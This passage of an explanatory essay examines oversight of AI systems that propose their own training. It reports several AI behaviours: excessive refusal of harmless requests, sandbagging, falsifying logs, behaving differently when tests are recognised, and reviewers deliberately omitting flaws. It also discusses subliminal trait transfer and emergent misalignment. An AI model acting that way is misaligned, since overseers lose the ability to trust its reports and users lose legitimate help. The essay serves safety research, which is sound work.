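The methods made the models safer on the available tests. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour it sees. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

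Higher leaderboard scores didn't always mean safer behaviour, however. For deception, the untrained model got 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. The winning method brought this down to 5.7, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard reached 5.4, which is about the same given the error. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of two failures, so they don't claim to know why.

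Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every failure, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people had to submit a single design without testing it, while the agents could test and revise theirs.

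Training that fixes one problem can damage a model's other abilities. To check for this, the evaluator gave every trained model 300 general knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts with precise instructions from IFEval. It compared the 95% confidence interval for each result, which allows for sampling error, with the interval for the model before training. A method failed if the new interval was entirely below the old one.

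This turned out to be a weak test. Suppose a model follows 70% of 200 prompts correctly before training and 60% afterwards. The two intervals, about 64% to 76% and about 53% to 67%, overlap, so the method passes despite the ten-point drop. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check was sure to catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. They say it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

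General knowledge held up in eight of the ten main runs and maths in seven, although maths fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run. Instruction-following fell in all ten, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in the runs for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Each of these drops was within the margin that the check allowed, and any one alone might be noise. But if each result were equally likely to go up or down, and the runs were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The runs weren't fully independent, since they used the same prompts and some of the same models, but the training very likely did make the models worse at following instructions.

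A better check would compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt, which makes smaller changes visible, or use more prompts. Either would make each trial a little more expensive or complicated. Anthropic describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than these results support. Chen and colleagues instead write "largely preserving general capability" in their abstract, which is closer to what the results show. But the check covers only three abilities, so a method could have made a model much worse at programming, for instance, and still passed.

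Other checks were more effective. In two larger experiments, teams of twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B to improve on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, so the researchers also rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. On the smaller model, the best submission to pass every check scored 21.61 on the combined safety measure. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but failed the refusal check. On the larger model, Chen and colleagues report that 84 of the 90 rejections involved excessive refusal. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen a considerably less useful model.

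### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to a model proposing its own training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. (Sonnet 5 scores 156 and this version of Opus scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.) The early version had been through some initial training with material relevant to alignment, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its released models.

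Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not propose new training methods. It worked on ten failures at once, using Petri's ratings as its score. The researchers rejected any dataset that made one of the failures significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. The last check matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

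In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

The result is impressive, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. In the main experiments, Petri was an independent test because nobody had used it to choose a method. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, and the 65% is the best of many attempts, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that a released model goes through. They also warn that the result covers only the ten failures and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

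The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The normal procedure has to deal with many more kinds of behaviour, including some, such as political bias, that the experiment didn't measure. Chen and colleagues make a more modest claim by measuring the solution against published training recipes for open models, which used about 300,000 to 1.4 million comparisons of answers.

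At a minute per example, one person could read all 2,400 examples in the dataset in about 40 hours, whereas most training datasets are too large to read in full. The reviewer would still have to work out how the examples would affect the model.

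## Why reading training data does not show what training will do

A reviewer who reads a proposed dataset can check that the answers are right, that the data matches the proposer's description, and that it contains nothing harmful or copied from a test. But the developers also need to know how the model will behave after training on the data, and a reviewer can be right about everything in the text and still mispredict that behavior.

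Each training example makes a particular response to a particular prompt a little more likely. But the model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on the example also changes its answers to prompts that aren't in the data. Many sets of weights would fit the examples about equally well but could produce quite different behavior on other prompts. Which set training produces depends partly on what the model learned earlier and on settings such as the learning rate, so nobody can work it out by reading the dataset. By contrast, a programmer can often work out what a short program does by reading it line by line.

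*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills. The data looked like ordinary training material, but Anthropic linked it to increased dishonesty in the model.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well people can predict such effects. They assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which introduced or increased some behaviour in a model trained on it. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and chose the likely effect from a list of eight, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check chose an effect that the dataset actually had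 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets had several of the eight effects.

The 86% score somewhat overstates how well the model predicted the effects of training. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually defaulted to it. If only the effect that each dataset was meant to have counts as correct, the model still did much better than the researchers (57% against 21%, with chance at 12.5%), but it missed that effect in over two-fifths of cases.

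The researchers typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset, and a more patient reviewer might do better. Ye and colleagues also looked for datasets with surprising effects, so the study can't show how common such effects are in ordinary training data. Many of the effects were modest, and some didn't recur when the team trained on the same data again.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

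In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but after training it sometimes names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

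Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, although later work achieved some transfer between different models by using a broader range of prompts. The paper also notes that misaligned behaviour can pass to a student this way. A model that writes its own training data meets the same-model condition, and one that writes data for its successor may well meet it.

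The signal seems to lie in small differences in probability. A model chooses each digit according to a set of probabilities, and the instruction to love cats shifts these slightly, so the teacher occasionally writes a different digit than it otherwise would. Nief and colleagues report an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared once training ignored the digits where the two models' predictions differed. A human reader cannot notice these differences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) likewise concludes that standard auditing of the data would miss the signal.

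But Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, with weaker effects at much lower or higher ranks. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They found no effect at any rank for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1.

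The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, also had a large effect. In one case, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt.

These results make subliminal learning look less general, but it still isn't safe to ignore. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't study the setting where the effect was strongest. Hu and colleagues also found that a dataset could carry a trait even when the student didn't acquire it, and that a different way of training could bring the trait out. A student's failure to change therefore doesn't prove the data is clean.

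### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws unexpectedly led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including saying it was willing to hurt people. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't have this effect.

A competent reader would object to this data because the code is plainly insecure, but would probably not foresee that the damage extends far beyond code. For example, a reviewer might reasonably approve some flawed code for training a security tool, assuming the model would learn only about code.

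*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original headline figure, misaligned answers about 20% of the time, came from eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts. For each model, they compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, because almost any extra training can make a model a little less safe.

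They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. In three others, it appeared in one of two training runs. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67.

The subject of the data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same benchmark. The benchmark includes questions about human safety, so the models may have learned some of this misalignment directly from the advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, on prompts outside the training subject, 26.8% of answers were misaligned after narrow medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. Emergent misalignment is real, but the evidence doesn't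 support a single rate that a reviewer could apply to a new dataset.

### Trial training runs

The most direct response is to do a trial training run and test the trained copy's behaviour with tests that the proposer hasn't seen. The developers should also compare that copy with one trained on ordinary data of the same kind. This gives them evidence about behaviour even if nobody understands why the data has its effect.

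A trial can still miss a problem, because it reveals only the behaviours that somebody tests for. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on code, 15 combinations of model and training run became less truthful or more misaligned, but only five became both. A developer who tested only for truthfulness, or only for misalignment, would have missed some of the affected models. A test can also be too noisy to detect a real change, as the capability check in Chen and colleagues' experiment probably was. And if the test uses a different system prompt from the one that users will encounter, a trait like Qwen's preference for wolves might not appear.

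Training runs also vary randomly, so a trial run can miss a side effect that appears when the developers train again on the same data. If a dataset produces a side effect in half of all runs, a single trial will miss it half the time, and three independent trials will all miss it one time in eight. Developers can avoid this problem by adopting the copy they tested instead of training again, but only if that copy is full-sized.

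Developers will often run trials on a smaller model than the one they plan to train, because small trials take much less compute. A developer who tried the insecure code on a model with 8 billion parameters would probably have seen nothing wrong. Ye and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since 82% of the datasets they found using a model with 1.7 billion parameters also affected one with 14 billion. But only 53% of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict carried over to all five of the other models they tried, compared with 84% of the easiest. Small trials are therefore least reliable for the same datasets whose effects are hardest to predict by reading.

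The length of the trial also matters. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task and showed almost no misalignment, but its misalignment then increased rapidly. The proposal would have passed a trial that stopped at step 8. But a developer who tests the copy at regular intervals can sometimes keep the benefit and avoid the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early prevented misalignment in five of seven affected cases while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned. This never worked with medical advice, because the misalignment developed as the model learned the skill.

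### Tracing behaviour back to examples

If a trial reveals bad behaviour, the developers will want to know which examples caused it. They could remove each example in turn and retrain the model, but that would take thousands of runs. Influence functions estimate the answer with less computation. Roughly, they compare the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights with the direction that would make the behaviour more common. An example that pushes the same way gets a high score.

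*Concept Influence* (2026) tests this approach on data that causes emergent misalignment, including insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples by how much they were estimated to contribute to traits such as sycophancy, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again to see whether the trait changed as expected. They found that examples of the same kind can differ considerably in how much harm they do.

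*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that training on high-scoring examples produces more misalignment and training on low-scoring ones produces less. But the researchers couldn't find a convincing explanation of what made an example influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, yet selecting data by those qualities worked less well than selecting it by influence. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another, so a list of bad examples made for one model might not work for its successor.

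Tracing also starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so it can't make up for a missing test. In a case of subliminal learning, it might return a list of number sequences, which the reviewer could then delete but would find no easier to understand.

### Predicting the effect before training

Developers would save a lot of computing power if they could predict a dataset's effect without training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict shifts in a model's preferences caused by training data that had no visible connection to those preferences. Neither a keyword search nor a review of the data by GPT-4o detected any of the shifts.

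Their own method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average these over the dataset and add a multiple of the average to the activations while the untrained model answers test questions. They then count how often the answers show the preference. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
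|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method took about a fifth of the computing time of real training, and its predictions for pandas and the UK were good. It got the direction right for Reagan but badly underestimated the size of the change, and it got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing what training would do. The method could be valuable for identifying datasets to investigate further, but a low prediction wouldn't be much reassurance.

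A similar technique uses persona vectors, which represent a trait as the average difference between a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use them to flag individual examples likely to shift the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss. Someone has to choose which traits to look for. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tries to make predictions about broad values instead of single examples.

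Hu and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of traits. They search for the system prompt under which the original model would be most likely to produce the dataset. If a prompt $s^*$ generated the responses $y$ to prompts $x$, the average error of any other candidate $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

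The first term is the unpredictability of the data itself, which is the same for every candidate. The second measures how much the candidate's responses differ from those of the true prompt, and is zero only when they match. So in theory the true prompt fits the data best, even if the data is all numbers. In practice the search is difficult and finds only an approximation. Given number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the search found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, did not succeed in any attempt.

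This is the best result so far for detecting a trait that readers can't see, though the main test involved four animals and one small model. The theory also assumes that a prompt gave the teacher its trait, and the search was less reliable when Hu and colleagues changed the teacher's activations directly.

All these methods examine the data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, instead had one language model predict how well another's proposals would work. They were training Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to a model's architecture, training objective or optimisation. A typical setup would need to score 25,600 proposals, which they estimate would cost more than $16 million to run. So they had GPT-6 Sol predict the gain from each proposal, using the results of 100 real experiments as a guide.

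The difficulty is that the proposer learns from the predictions. In simplified form, its real average gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real gain}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{predicted gain}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{real gain} - \text{predicted gain}]$$

and training raises only the first term on the right. If the predictor overrates a certain kind of change, the proposer will learn to suggest more of it. In one case the predictor expected an optimiser change to help when it actually made the model worse, and the share of relevant proposals that used it rose from 30% to 79%.

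Lin and colleagues therefore paused training three times, ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and gave it the results. This brought the total to 200 real runs. After the first update, the share of proposals with the bad optimiser change fell to 8%. In a longer version with a fourth update, the predictor correctly identified the better of two proposals in 61% to 69% of pairs. Without the updates, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance.

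An AI reviewer of training proposals could face the same problem if developers train the proposer on its verdicts. A reviewer that was accurate at first might become misleading as the proposer learns what the reviewer overrates. Checking the proposals the reviewer rates highest seems a sensible defence, and in Lin and colleagues' experiment this worked better than checking a random selection.

But 61% is not much better than chance, and the predictions concerned only validation loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lin and colleagues didn't test proposals for new training data or predict changes in honesty or safety. To predict those changes, a developer would need real runs with good behavioural tests, so the limits of trial runs would affect the predictor too.

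### Are changes to data harder to oversee than changes to algorithms?

In a post from the time of GPT-4 about work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Quintin Pope argues that having AI systems improve training data is riskier than having them improve training algorithms, which he takes to include architectures, optimisers, loss functions and training settings. The group called this view tentative and gave three reasons for it. First, a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, while changes to algorithms tend to be "value neutral". Second, AI systems were closer to automating work on data than work on algorithms. Third, a new architecture or optimiser seemed unlikely to stop existing alignment methods from working.

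If that is right, reviewers can judge most algorithmic changes by whether they improve performance, but must check data changes for many kinds of side effects. Pope also describes how small faults could accumulate. Suppose a model is slightly biased against a group of people, and it cleans its successor's training data by removing text that seems factually implausible. It will remove a few too many favourable texts about that group. The successor will be a little more biased and will remove even more such texts from the next dataset, though a reviewer might find nearly every deletion defensible.

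The reason about automation now looks dated, because Lin and colleagues' model proposes useful changes to architectures and optimisers. A more serious objection is that training settings can determine what a model learns from the same data. Nief and colleagues made a preference appear or vanish by changing the LoRA rank. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 97.7% of task performance. A proposer could describe raising the rate back to the default as routine tuning. Loss functions are an even clearer exception, because they specify what training rewards.

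Pope could reply that the data still supplied the trait in these experiments, and that a higher learning rate wouldn't by itself make a model love wolves or want to hurt people. That seems correct, and it is a good reason to spend more effort on reviewing data, but not to review data separately from training settings. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the monitor's approval applied only to the exact code the agent submitted. Developers could similarly approve a dataset only for use with specific training settings and a specific model, and require a new review if any of the three changed.

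## What it means to trust a weaker reviewer

Tying an approval to an exact dataset, model and set of training settings only helps if the reviewer reports its findings honestly. Developers can try to get an honest reviewer by choosing a model that is older or smaller than the proposer, on the theory that a weaker model is easier to trust. Trusting a reviewer in this sense means believing that it won't deliberately mislead the developers, though it may still often be wrong.

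Suppose a reviewer reads 40 bad proposals and approves four. If it is honest, it may have approved those four because it couldn't follow the maths. Developers can find out what kind of proposal it misses and send that kind to someone else. If it is dishonest, it may have understood all 40 and approved the four that served some aim of its own. The catch rate is 90% either way, but a dishonest reviewer would let through the proposals it most wanted approved, and making it more skilled could make matters worse.

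Accuracy is also much easier to measure than trustworthiness. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a usually stronger "Houdini" from getting past it. They measured how often each Guard won, but those results can't show whether a Guard would ever choose to let Houdini win, because the researchers assumed that the Guards were trustworthy and told them to try to stop Houdini.

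### Three grounds for trust

One reason to trust a reviewer is that it is not capable enough to deceive strategically. To mislead developers repeatedly without being caught, a reviewer would have to plan its verdicts without mentioning the plan in its written reasoning, and follow it across many separate reviews. Anthropic examined similar skills in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. The model rarely completed a secret task without giving itself away, and none of the recent models in another test could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. An older or smaller reviewer would probably be worse at such tasks.

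Good results in behavioural and internal tests are another reason to trust a reviewer. Developers can put the reviewer in situations where deception would benefit it and examine its activations for signs of a hidden aim. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model has a bad aim in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which only certain inputs trigger. Tests are more likely to detect the coherent kind, since many more inputs could reveal it. A reviewer could therefore pass thousands of tests and still mislead developers about one unusual type of proposal.

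The remaining reason to trust a reviewer is a known training history. If developers know what the model learned from and what training rewarded, they can judge whether anything in training encouraged deception. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training for this purpose. In tests on known problems, the monitor reliably detected every dataset that researchers had previously linked to emergent misalignment, and about 90% of the reward hacks. Even so, Anthropic trained the model on some faulty tasks before noticing them, and admits that it didn't know how risky the model was when it was first deployed internally.

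The three grounds support each other. If a reviewer can't keep a secret, for example, testing is more likely to reveal a bad aim. But they can also fail together, because a model that is better at deception than developers think will also do better on their tests than it should. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* relied partly on Claude Opus 4's lack of coherent dangerous goals and its limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The company was moderately confident of both but considered them insufficient on their own.

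Outside researchers can also check some of these grounds. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, to spend four months inside the company investigating its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether tests or internal use have revealed any attempt to do so, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

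### The argument for a weaker reviewer

The case for using a weaker model to review a stronger one's proposals depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer will not deliberately mislead the developers.
2. The tests that support this belief are valid.
3. The proposer has not influenced the reviewer's training or inputs.
4. The reviewer is skilled enough for this particular review.

If all four are true, a flag is an honest warning, and an approval means a competent reader looked for problems and found none.

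One problem with the premise about honesty is that a reviewer needs very little skill to mislead people, since it only has to leave a flaw out of its report. A dishonest proposer has the harder task of writing a flawed dataset that looks sound. Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may not require much reasoning. But the reviewer would still need a stable aim and would have to recognise which flaws served it. If it ignored flaws indiscriminately, it would do badly on ordinary tests of accuracy. So when a weak model misses a flaw, it is more likely to have made a mistake than to have done so deliberately, though tests could overlook a rare deception.

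### Whether models recognise tests

The premise about valid tests differs from the others. If the tests are invalid, the reviewer may still be honest, but the developers no longer have a good reason to think so. The main worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on tests of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) repeats these figures and adds that recognizing such tests affected how often o3 misbehaved.

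These percentages count only what a model writes down. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls them a lower bound, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time but don't obviously act as though they were unaware of it. The paper also cites an earlier study that asked nine frontier models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A score of 0.95 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 95% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

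More recent measurements are mixed. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often. Anthropic's figures, which also draw on the model's internal activations, have risen. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and apparently let this influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two 43% figures measure different things, so they aren't comparable.

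Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't say whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. That is what a developer most needs to know. If recognition has no effect on a reviewer's verdicts, the test is still valid. Evidence on the size and direction of the effect is mixed:

- In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes adding one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.
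- OpenAI found the opposite in November, when it compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing written statements of test awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download.

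OpenAI's study suggests an explanation for its surprising result. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A reviewer might similarly become too lenient if it thought developers were testing it for false alarms. The tests only roughly matched real cases, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore misleading about how often the models would misbehave, but fairly useful for comparing them.

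A weaker reviewer probably recognises fewer tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognition increases with model size, though it also found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of any of six models. But a reviewer weaker than the newest model may still be very capable. Claude Opus 4.6 would now count as an older model, but Apollo said it couldn't properly assess it, partly because of the model's strong test awareness (*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

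Developers can also make the tests resemble the reviewer's real work. A reviewer of training data mostly reads text and gives a verdict, which is much easier to imitate than the whole computer system that testing an agent may require. Small inconsistencies in an imitation system can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Developers could also show the reviewer the same 100 flawed proposals twice, presented once as a test and once as a real decision. If it flags 80 in one version and 50 in the other, its test results are a poor guide to its real work. Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the reviewer might have recognised both versions as tests.

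This reply seems to me good enough for a reviewer of modest ability doing a routine job, but weak for a reviewer near the frontier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

### Influence and skill

The premise that the proposer hasn't influenced the reviewer can't be literally true, because the reviewer has to read the proposal. Models can also influence each other through training, now that they write so much training material for each other. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones.

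Developers can use dates to check whether the proposer could have influenced the reviewer's training. If they finished training the reviewer before the proposer existed, the reviewer can't have learned from the proposer's outputs, though the two may still share ancestors. Developers can also limit the proposer's influence on the reviewer's inputs to the proposal itself, for example by taking the data and settings directly from the files that training will use instead of relying on the proposer's summary. A persuasive explanation in the proposal may still sway the reviewer, so it's worth checking whether the verdict changes without it.

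The premise about skill is hard to satisfy because developers most want help with proposals they don't understand, and a weaker model may not understand them either, however honest it is. The best response is to give the reviewer a narrower job. For example, it may be unable to predict how a dataset will change a model's character but still able to check whether the dataset contains test questions. Developers should treat its approval as covering only that check and use trial training runs or human experts for the rest.

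### Three borderline cases

When developers give an old model new tools, its weights and training history stay the same. If the tool is a calculator or a search over fixed files, they mainly need to retest the model's accuracy. Memory that lasts between reviews is a more serious change, because the model could now pursue a plan that it would previously have forgotten. Web access or messages from other agents could also expose it to text that the proposer wrote.

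OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related experience with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring. The comparison isn't exact because this was a new model, but the case shows that results from short tasks may not hold once a model can work for much longer.

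A small model trained on the proposer's outputs may be too weak to deceive anyone strategically, but it could still inherit a tendency to approve the kind of work the proposer produces. Reading the outputs wouldn't rule this out, because traits can pass through data that looks unrelated to them. Developers should treat the model as an untrusted reviewer, and a model of similar size with a separate training history would be a better choice.

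The third case is a trusted reviewer that developers later retrain on data it approved. Suppose the reviewer accidentally misses a flaw in a dataset, and training on that dataset makes it slightly more tolerant of such flaws. It will miss more of them in the next batch, which may then be used to train it again. If the proposer wrote the data, the reviewer's approval has also let the proposer influence the reviewer's training.

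Earlier test results don't carry over to the retrained model. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training with the released version, which had been trained further. In a test where the model could falsify logs, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about how the task was graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about grading or monitoring rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement on the first test came from better motives or from reasoning that the model no longer wrote down.

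Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping an unchanged copy of the reviewer. The copy can keep reviewing while they test the retrained version, and they can compare the two versions' verdicts on the same proposals. They should also have someone else review any data intended for the reviewer's training. The copy will gradually become less accurate as proposers improve, but the evidence that it is honest will still hold.

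### When to establish trust again

A sensible rule is to repeat the tests that a change could have made out of date:

| What has changed | Test honesty again? | Test accuracy again? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's weights | Yes, in full | Yes |
| Tools that only calculate or search fixed files | Usually not | Yes |
| Lasting memory, web access or contact with other agents | Yes | Yes |
| The kind of proposal under review | Yes, if much more depends on the verdict | Yes |
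| The proposer, after an upgrade | Check whether its explanations sway the reviewer | Yes |
| What developers know about the reviewer's training | Yes, if it weakens the earlier evidence | Only if it affects earlier accuracy tests |

The last row matters because trust can become unjustified even when the reviewer stays the same. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to keep things out of its reasoning, which would make that reasoning less useful as evidence of honesty. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so anyone using either as a trusted reviewer would have had to reconsider the evidence for trusting it.

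Developers must also use new tests that they haven't used to correct the reviewer. If they train the reviewer until it passes the test that revealed a fault, the pass is weak evidence of honesty, because the reviewer may have learned little more than how to pass that test. Anthropic says it avoids this by using separate material to train a correction, refine it and check the final result.

A new model doesn't become trustworthy just because a trusted one reviewed its training. Engels and colleagues analyse a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps can make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each stage independently had a 90% chance of success, a chain of five would succeed about 59% of the time.

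## The capability gap between proposer and reviewer

An honest reviewer is only useful if it can find the flaws in the proposals it reads. This depends on how good the reviewer is at telling sound proposals from bad ones, compared with how good the proposer is at writing proposals that look sound. Developers often compare models by general benchmark scores, which can be misleading here because two models with equal scores could differ greatly in these skills.

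Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all the models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors weren't confined to harder problems.

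Weaker models tended to make obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which produced a tidy solution with a wrong answer. A reviewer that catches most of an old proposer's errors could therefore miss most of a newer, stronger one's.

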